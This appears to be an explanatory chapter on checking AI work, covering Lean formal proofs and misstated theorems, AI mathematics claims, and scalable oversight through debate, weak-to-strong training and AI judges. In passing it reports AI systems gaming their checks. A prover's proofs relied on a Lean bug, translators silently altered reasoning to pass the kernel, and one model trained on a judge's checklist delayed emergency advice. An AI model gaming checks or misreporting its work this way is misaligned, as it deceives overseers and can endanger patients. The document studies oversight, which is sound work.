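People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement with its definitions, and make sure that every proof goes through the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Developers have fixed the bug, but a system rewarded for every accepted proof is likely to find any others.

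The formal statement is a bigger problem, because no program can tell whether it expresses what people meant.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives. Subtraction must still return a natural number for every pair, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean's *Natural numbers* proves that 5 − 10 = 0 in a single step. Division by zero also gives 0. On the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Johan Commelin explains that such conventions save users from checking many tedious conditions but can occasionally backfire.

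Suppose an examiner wants an AI to prove that if you subtract *b* from *a* and then add *b* again, you get *a*. The examiner declares both to be natural numbers and writes

$$(a-b)+b=a$$

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. The formal statement is false, so no system can prove it, and an examiner who doesn't notice will record a failure. Declaring *a* and *b* as integers, or adding the condition that *b* is no larger than *a*, would fix the problem.

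The opposite fault is more dangerous because it looks like success. Suppose a planner wants a journey time *t*, in hours, that keeps the average speed over 100 kilometres below 1 km/h, and asks for a proof that

$$\text{there is a real number } t \text{ such that } \frac{100}{t}<1$$

Any time above 100 hours works, but so does *t* = 0, because Lean defines 100/0 as 0. The planner forgot to require that *t* be greater than zero, so the kernel will rightly accept a proof that the slowest journey takes zero hours. Anyone can find this mistake by trying a few extreme values in the statement, without reading the proof.

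Faults in formal versions of real theorems can be harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One formal version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so it is false for the empty set. Another reverses the order of the claim, requiring only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point satisfies it by itself. Programs that translate mathematics into Lean automatically would accept both versions.

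Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings and proved a fault in 398 cases, for example by finding numbers that make a theorem false. The rest need human judgement. In one problem, the conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

The auditors' objections also need checking. They say a linear algebra exercise omits a condition the theorem requires, that a space has finitely many dimensions. But the theorem is also true in infinitely many dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, a standard assumption that Lean's mathematical library uses freely.

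### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

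On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins faster until its speed becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a proof in Lean.

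The proof does not settle what happens without an outside force. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. According to TVP World, the Clay Institute considers an award only after a proof has appeared in an approved academic outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and been broadly accepted.

OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that some of the arguments differ. In one step, the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses five more. The Lean theorem therefore assumes more to reach the same conclusion, though this weaker theorem was evidently enough to complete the proof. In the step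 that bounds the effect of pressure, both the formula and the method differ. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, but also traced these two by hand.

They attribute the mismatch to the way an AI translates a proof into Lean, revising its version until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process checks that the reasoning is still the same, and if the original is wrong, the AI has to change the reasoning to succeed. In a small experiment, they gave a chatbot a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The accompanying proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original proof was right.

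*LeanSide* (2026) found the same tendency in a program that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the program had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so the error rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps. Often it had silently corrected the student's mistake, hiding what a teacher would most want to find.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version lemma by lemma.

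They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution of the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. So there is good evidence for the theorem, but the Lean proof does not show that the paper's proof is correct, and mathematicians have to read the paper to learn the method.

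### The 722 manuscripts and later claims

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it in clearer language. Formalising it was harder. In one team's attempt, the automated system filled gaps with placeholder structures that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a version but assumed the two deepest results it needed without proving them.

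In August OpenAI released ten more results with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) took the absence of the word "sorry", which marks a gap in a Lean proof, as a sign that every step was verified. Added axioms or assumptions like those in the Erdős case don't require a "sorry", so readers also need to check for them.

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. If each manuscript took a referee two weeks, one person would need about 30 working years to read them all. When there is a Lean proof, the referee only has to run the code and check that the formal statement matches the claim, which may take only hours if the definitions are familiar. Nobody independent seems to have assessed the collection as a whole yet.

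The number 722 also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because that depends on how many problems it tried. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI recommended that companies publish how they select problems. The panel also asked for Lean proofs and for money to pay experts to analyse the results.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. The first covers the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The second disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast programs can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the material for both, and a group that includes two of the hypothesis's original proposers is to examine the second. The third is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces,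 is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem.

OpenAI at first kept the Yang–Mills proof secret and gave it to a committee of five physicists. The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members had checked that the statement in the Lean version, which runs to about a million lines of code, matched the real problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released. Proof assistants make it possible to divide the work this way, with people judging the statement and a machine checking the steps. But OpenAI chose the committee, so independent specialists should repeat the comparison now that the code is public.

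Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and implies that prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be. Lean's library already contains a formal statement of it, only a few lines long. The statement has to exclude some known zeros and the point 1, where the function is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value.

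James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. The newspaper's later article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem. Both reports may be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs without gaps.

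On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can also break down without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and no outsider had checked it. Neither claim was settled by late November.

### Proof without understanding

Alpöge admitted that he did not fully understand the parts of the argument Claude had supplied. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release such a proof. Since almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for its explanation and for ideas they could use elsewhere. A million lines of code that nobody can follow may offer neither. Park argues more broadly that understanding, unlike a proof, is an ability rather than a product, and that a country loses it if it stops training people to do mathematics.

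Other mathematicians are less worried. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. A verified proof is useful even before anyone understands it, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true. People can also come to understand the proof later by simplifying the machine's argument, as with the Erdős result, and a long proof is easier to study once they know it's correct.

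Mathematicians do want more than a verified proof, but that objection gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true. The kernel can reliably check whether a superhuman system made an error in its proof, provided the formal statement matches the problem. As Park notes, a valid proof can answer a badly specified question. Checking the statement therefore still requires understanding, and the physicists on the Yang–Mills committee had to know the subject to compare the code with the problem.

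### Why most fields have no such checker

A kernel can settle a mathematical claim because axioms and definitions fix what the claim is about. No axioms imply that a particular woman has cancer, so radiologists' readings and biopsies have to serve as the answer key for mammograms. An engineer can prove from certain equations that a bridge will carry a load, but only measurements can show whether the steel behaves as the equations predict.

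Software is an intermediate case. A programmer can state formally that a program sorts a list, and a proof assistant can verify it for every possible list. The statement must require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. "Fix the problem this user reported" is much harder to state formally, so SWE-bench relies on a few tests that its designers hope represent the user's intention.

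Many decisions have no agreed formal goal. People can't write down what would make a business strategy or an essay correct, and they often discover what they wanted only after seeing the result.

Even in mathematics, researchers still write most proofs in ordinary language. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. When even the experts cannot follow a system's argument, they need another way to judge it, such as having two models debate it in front of them.

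## Weaker judges grading stronger systems

Many questions have no solver, formal rule, later outcome or proof to settle them. For these, a person or a smaller model has to judge a stronger system's answer, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Most of their proposals rest on the hope that checking an answer, or a criticism of an answer, is easier than producing one.

### Two debaters and a judge who has not read the story

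In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A judge who would miss the flaw in an argument may recognise it when the other debater points it out. This works only if arguing persuasively for the truth is easier than arguing persuasively for a falsehood, and only experiments can show whether it is.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using language models that are now obsolete. They made the judge weaker than the debaters by withholding information. Each question was about a science-fiction story of around 7,000 tokens and came with two answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. The debaters, two copies of the same model, read the story, but the judge did not.

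Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters saw the earlier arguments, made private notes, and wrote up to 150 words defending their own answer. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations and picked an answer after the last round.

The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer in up to 300 words a round and the judge could ask it questions. In half of the cases the model had to defend the wrong answer, and the judge did not know which cases these were. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

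| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A lone adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study and is probably a little low for these questions, because Khan and colleagues chose ones with clear answers. Even so, debate brought people who had not read the story close to the accuracy of people who had. Debate also helped the AI judges a lot, but they stayed well behind.

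The human judges also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues dropped every debate verdict given with less than 75% confidence, the remaining 65% of verdicts were right 94% of the time. That implies the dropped verdicts were right about 77% of the time. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and spend more effort on the others.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the most convincing. In debates this made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. With lone advisers it helped those arguing for wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate. A lone adviser can leave out the passage that refutes its answer, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know to ask for it. In a debate,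 the opponent has a reason to quote that passage.

Developers can count how often a debater wins without knowing the right answers, so they could train models to win debates on questions that have no answer key. If the result holds more widely, this training would also make the judges more accurate.

There are good reasons to doubt that this result holds everywhere. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, whereas people would expect a superhuman system to reason better. The quotation program also stopped the debater with the wrong answer from inventing a passage, but on questions where nobody can quote the evidence, a false account may be as coherent as the true one. Earlier training had also pushed these models towards honesty, and a model skilled at deceiving people might argue better for wrong answers.

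### Where later debates helped and where they failed

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes early tests on similar reading questions in which debate often did no better than simple baselines. Results since 2024 suggest some of the conditions under which debate helps.

Whether debate helps depends partly on what the judge believes beforehand. Khan's judges were close to guessing at the start, so almost anything they learned was a gain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of the judge's opinion before the debate. Debate improved the human judges' verdicts, but most of the AI judges did not improve as much. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The rise was barely statistically significant and the fall narrowly missed significance, so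 neither is strong evidence alone.

A debate can make a good judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 before hearing any arguments. After the debate, the judge corrects half of the 20 wrong verdicts, a gain of 10, but also reverses 15% of the 80 right ones, a loss of 12. The judge ends up with 78 right answers, even though the debate was far more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one.

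Debate can also help a judge grade a single answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows a weaker judge a problem and a stronger model's answer. In a debate, the judge also sees a critic's opinion of the answer or argument about it. The paper compares debate with a lone adviser and with showing the judge only the answer, and concludes that debate helps weaker judges.

Extra rounds of argument helped in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts. Training with a weakened judge that was given an answer, a criticism and a reply led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge given only the answer and the criticism. A reply may help a weaker judge more. But the judge's verdicts also became less reliable during training, and how quickly this happened seemed to matter more for accuracy than how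 good the judge was.

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden faults in code. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but the rates in all four games fell as the gap widened.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two advisers work together instead of competing, and reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports that judges became 12.9% more accurate on average. This seems promising where the judge is much weaker than the advisers, since the judge no longer has to weigh two polished arguments. However, the method needs a disagreement that comes down to something checkable.

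### Whether explanations help people or only reassure them

Most people who use AI get one answer with reasons attached, rather than a debate, and decide whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the same structure as consulting a lone adviser, and that many of the errors people make with such advisers happen because the adviser obscures the evidence.

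It is hard to tell whether explanations make people more accurate or only more trusting, because more trust can itself raise accuracy. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the 80 right answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 60 + 12 = 72 cases. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers and reject only 1 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 76 + 1 = 77 cases. But they now accept 95% of all answers and catch 1 error instead of 12. A study has to report results for right and wrong answers separately to reveal this.

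Khan's experiment avoids the problem because the adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge who believed everything would score 50%. People scored 78% with an adviser and 60% without one. The one-sided explanations made people more accurate, most likely because they contained verified quotations. The AI judges gained only six points from the adviser, and it was their accuracy that fell as advisers became more persuasive.

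Explanations may also raise trust without improving accuracy. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that chatbots' step-by-step reasoning encourages people to defer to them, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They report no measurements of their own, but cite a study in which explanations raised trust even when their content was random. They would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which goes too far if the reasons contain something a reader can check.

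Advice can also do harm even when it comes without an explanation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites a mammography study in which an AI's wrong suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, which probably protected them somewhat.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

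A weaker judge can also supply training examples instead of grading finished answers, but the stronger model may then learn to copy the judge's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The share of the gap that the weak labels recovered is

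$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is a model's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student trained on its labels 80%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the share is one half.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the large model's general training, which has already taught it a great deal about the task, so the labels mainly indicate which of its abilities to use. A supervisor whose labels show what the task is can therefore be useful even if it is not very good at the task.

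How much of the gap the student recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. Using a chain of intermediate models as supervisors improved the chess results.

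The students did worst at predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to judging a chatbot, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap. When the gap was large, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that the student's errors depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and that too much training on weak labels does harm.

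Burns and colleagues name two ways their test may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could imitate human errors more easily than their large models could imitate a small model's errors. Their large models had also read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, and no such text exists for abilities beyond those of humans. A further problem with the measure is that computing the share requires correct labels, so nobody can compute it for the questions on which people most need the method.

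Results with other models vary. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used image classifiers and found that students recovered a steadily smaller share of the performance gap as the gap between supervisor and student widened. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained 12 pairs of small language models on 15 tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy. Students averaged 82.5% when trained on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% when trained on correct labels, so the supervisors' labels recovered about 46% of the gap.

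Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time, so it had evidently learned something new from the supervisor.

### AI judges that favour their own kind of mistake

If differences between models help in training, a judge that resembles the model it grades should be less reliable. Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it makes the same mistake as the model, it will mark the mistake as correct.

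To test this, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that good models don't score highly on just because they are usually right. The usual measure is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*ₒᵦₛ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑₓₚ is the share to expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree in this sense on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the models' probabilities.

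In one study, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model was right 41% of the time and the larger one 51%, so the judge had ranked them the wrong way round.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The judges also gave higher marks to similar models from outside their own family, so a tester can't remove the bias by choosing a judge from another company. In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. The evidence is correlational and covers only models from 2024 and earlier, and the researchers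 say they can't show that similarity causes the higher marks. The result is still a reason to worry about debates between two copies of one model, since neither copy will point out an error that both would make.

Medical examples collected by Abou Mrad and colleagues show what AI judges tend to miss and how much their verdicts depend on their instructions. Eight judge designs were good at spotting added or altered facts in clinical notes, but they did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In a test of advice about children's health, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial note-taking systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

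High agreement with doctors can hide such failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a judge that agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, raises five false alarms and misses five unsafe notes. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

The failures get worse when developers train a model on the judge's scores. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, the judge added up points for items on a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points with other advice. It ended up scoring lower than the model without this training on physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

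### A judge who cannot tell two things apart

Even an unbiased judge can grade only by the differences it notices. Mahran (2026) builds a theory on this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Testers already accept that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, usually because the model might have done better with a better question. Mahran argues that the judge also limits what a test can show.

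A smaller version of Mahran's example has four worked solutions to a problem. Two end in the answer 3 and two in 8, and in each pair one has sound reasoning and the other flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer, so it puts the 3s in one group and the 8s in the other.

The judge now shows a model each solution in turn and asks for a similar one. It accepts any reply it can't tell apart from the solution it showed. The table shows how four models would do if each tried to pass.

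| What the model notices | Groups it sorts the four into | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One | Fails |
| Only the reasoning | Sound, flawed | Fails |
| Only the answer | 3s, 8s | Passes |
| Both | Four separate solutions | Passes |

A model that can't tell a 3 from an 8 has to give both the same reply, so it gets one of them wrong. But a model that reads the reasoning and the answer gets the same mark as one that reads only the answer, because the judge never sees the difference. Of the 15 ways to sort four things into groups, passing this test rules out 11, and the judge can't choose between the other four.

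A pass therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can distinguish. Harder questions don't raise that bound if the judge still can't tell good replies from bad ones. The judge also can't discover what it misses by examining solutions one at a time, because two that differ only in their reasoning look the same to it.

Strictly, the floor concerns which distinctions a judge can make, not how well it judges. A model must be able to tell sound from flawed reasoning to mark proofs reliably, but a model that can do this may still mark them badly. A program that copies whatever it receives would pass the judge's test without understanding any of it.

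This theory comes from a recent single-author preprint and makes three simplifying assumptions: a model always gives the same reply to the same input, it can tell two inputs apart either fully or not at all, and the judge tries every input. The theory can be extended to cover random replies. A model that can't tell two inputs apart and replies at random passes on both at most a quarter of the time. If the judge repeats the pair five times, the chance of passing every time is at most about 1 in 1,000. No judge can try every input in practice, so a real pass is weaker evidence than a pass in the theory. Mahran uses the theory to interpret published experiments but has not yet tested its predictions.

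The limit applies to a judge with a given set of tools, and people can give the judge better ones. A proof assistant lets a mathematician distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, even at a million lines. Checking two answers for consistency can expose an error that neither reveals alone. Debate, which Mahran's theory doesn't model, may work in a similar way. If a debater says that the third line of a solution divides by zero, a judge who would have read only the final answer can now check that line.

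Adding another judge helps only if it notices something the first judge misses. Suppose a second judge reads only the reasoning, and so also sorts the four solutions into two groups. Neither judge alone can tell all four apart, but together they can, and only a model that distinguishes all four can pass both tests. Asking the first judge again, or adding a second that also reads only the answers, would add nothing.

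Panels of AI judges may often disappoint because the judges share mistakes. In one study of advice about children's health, several models together agreed with physicians no better than the best single model did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. If Goel and colleagues are right that stronger models make increasingly similar mistakes, using models from different companies will add little variety. A panel that mixes people, models and programs that run the code or check the sources would probably catch more mistakes.

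If only one judge on a panel of three notices a flaw, a majority vote will discard the objection. Investigating every objection avoids this but produces more false alarms. If each judge objects to 5% of good answers, independently of the others, about 14% of good answers will draw at least one objection.
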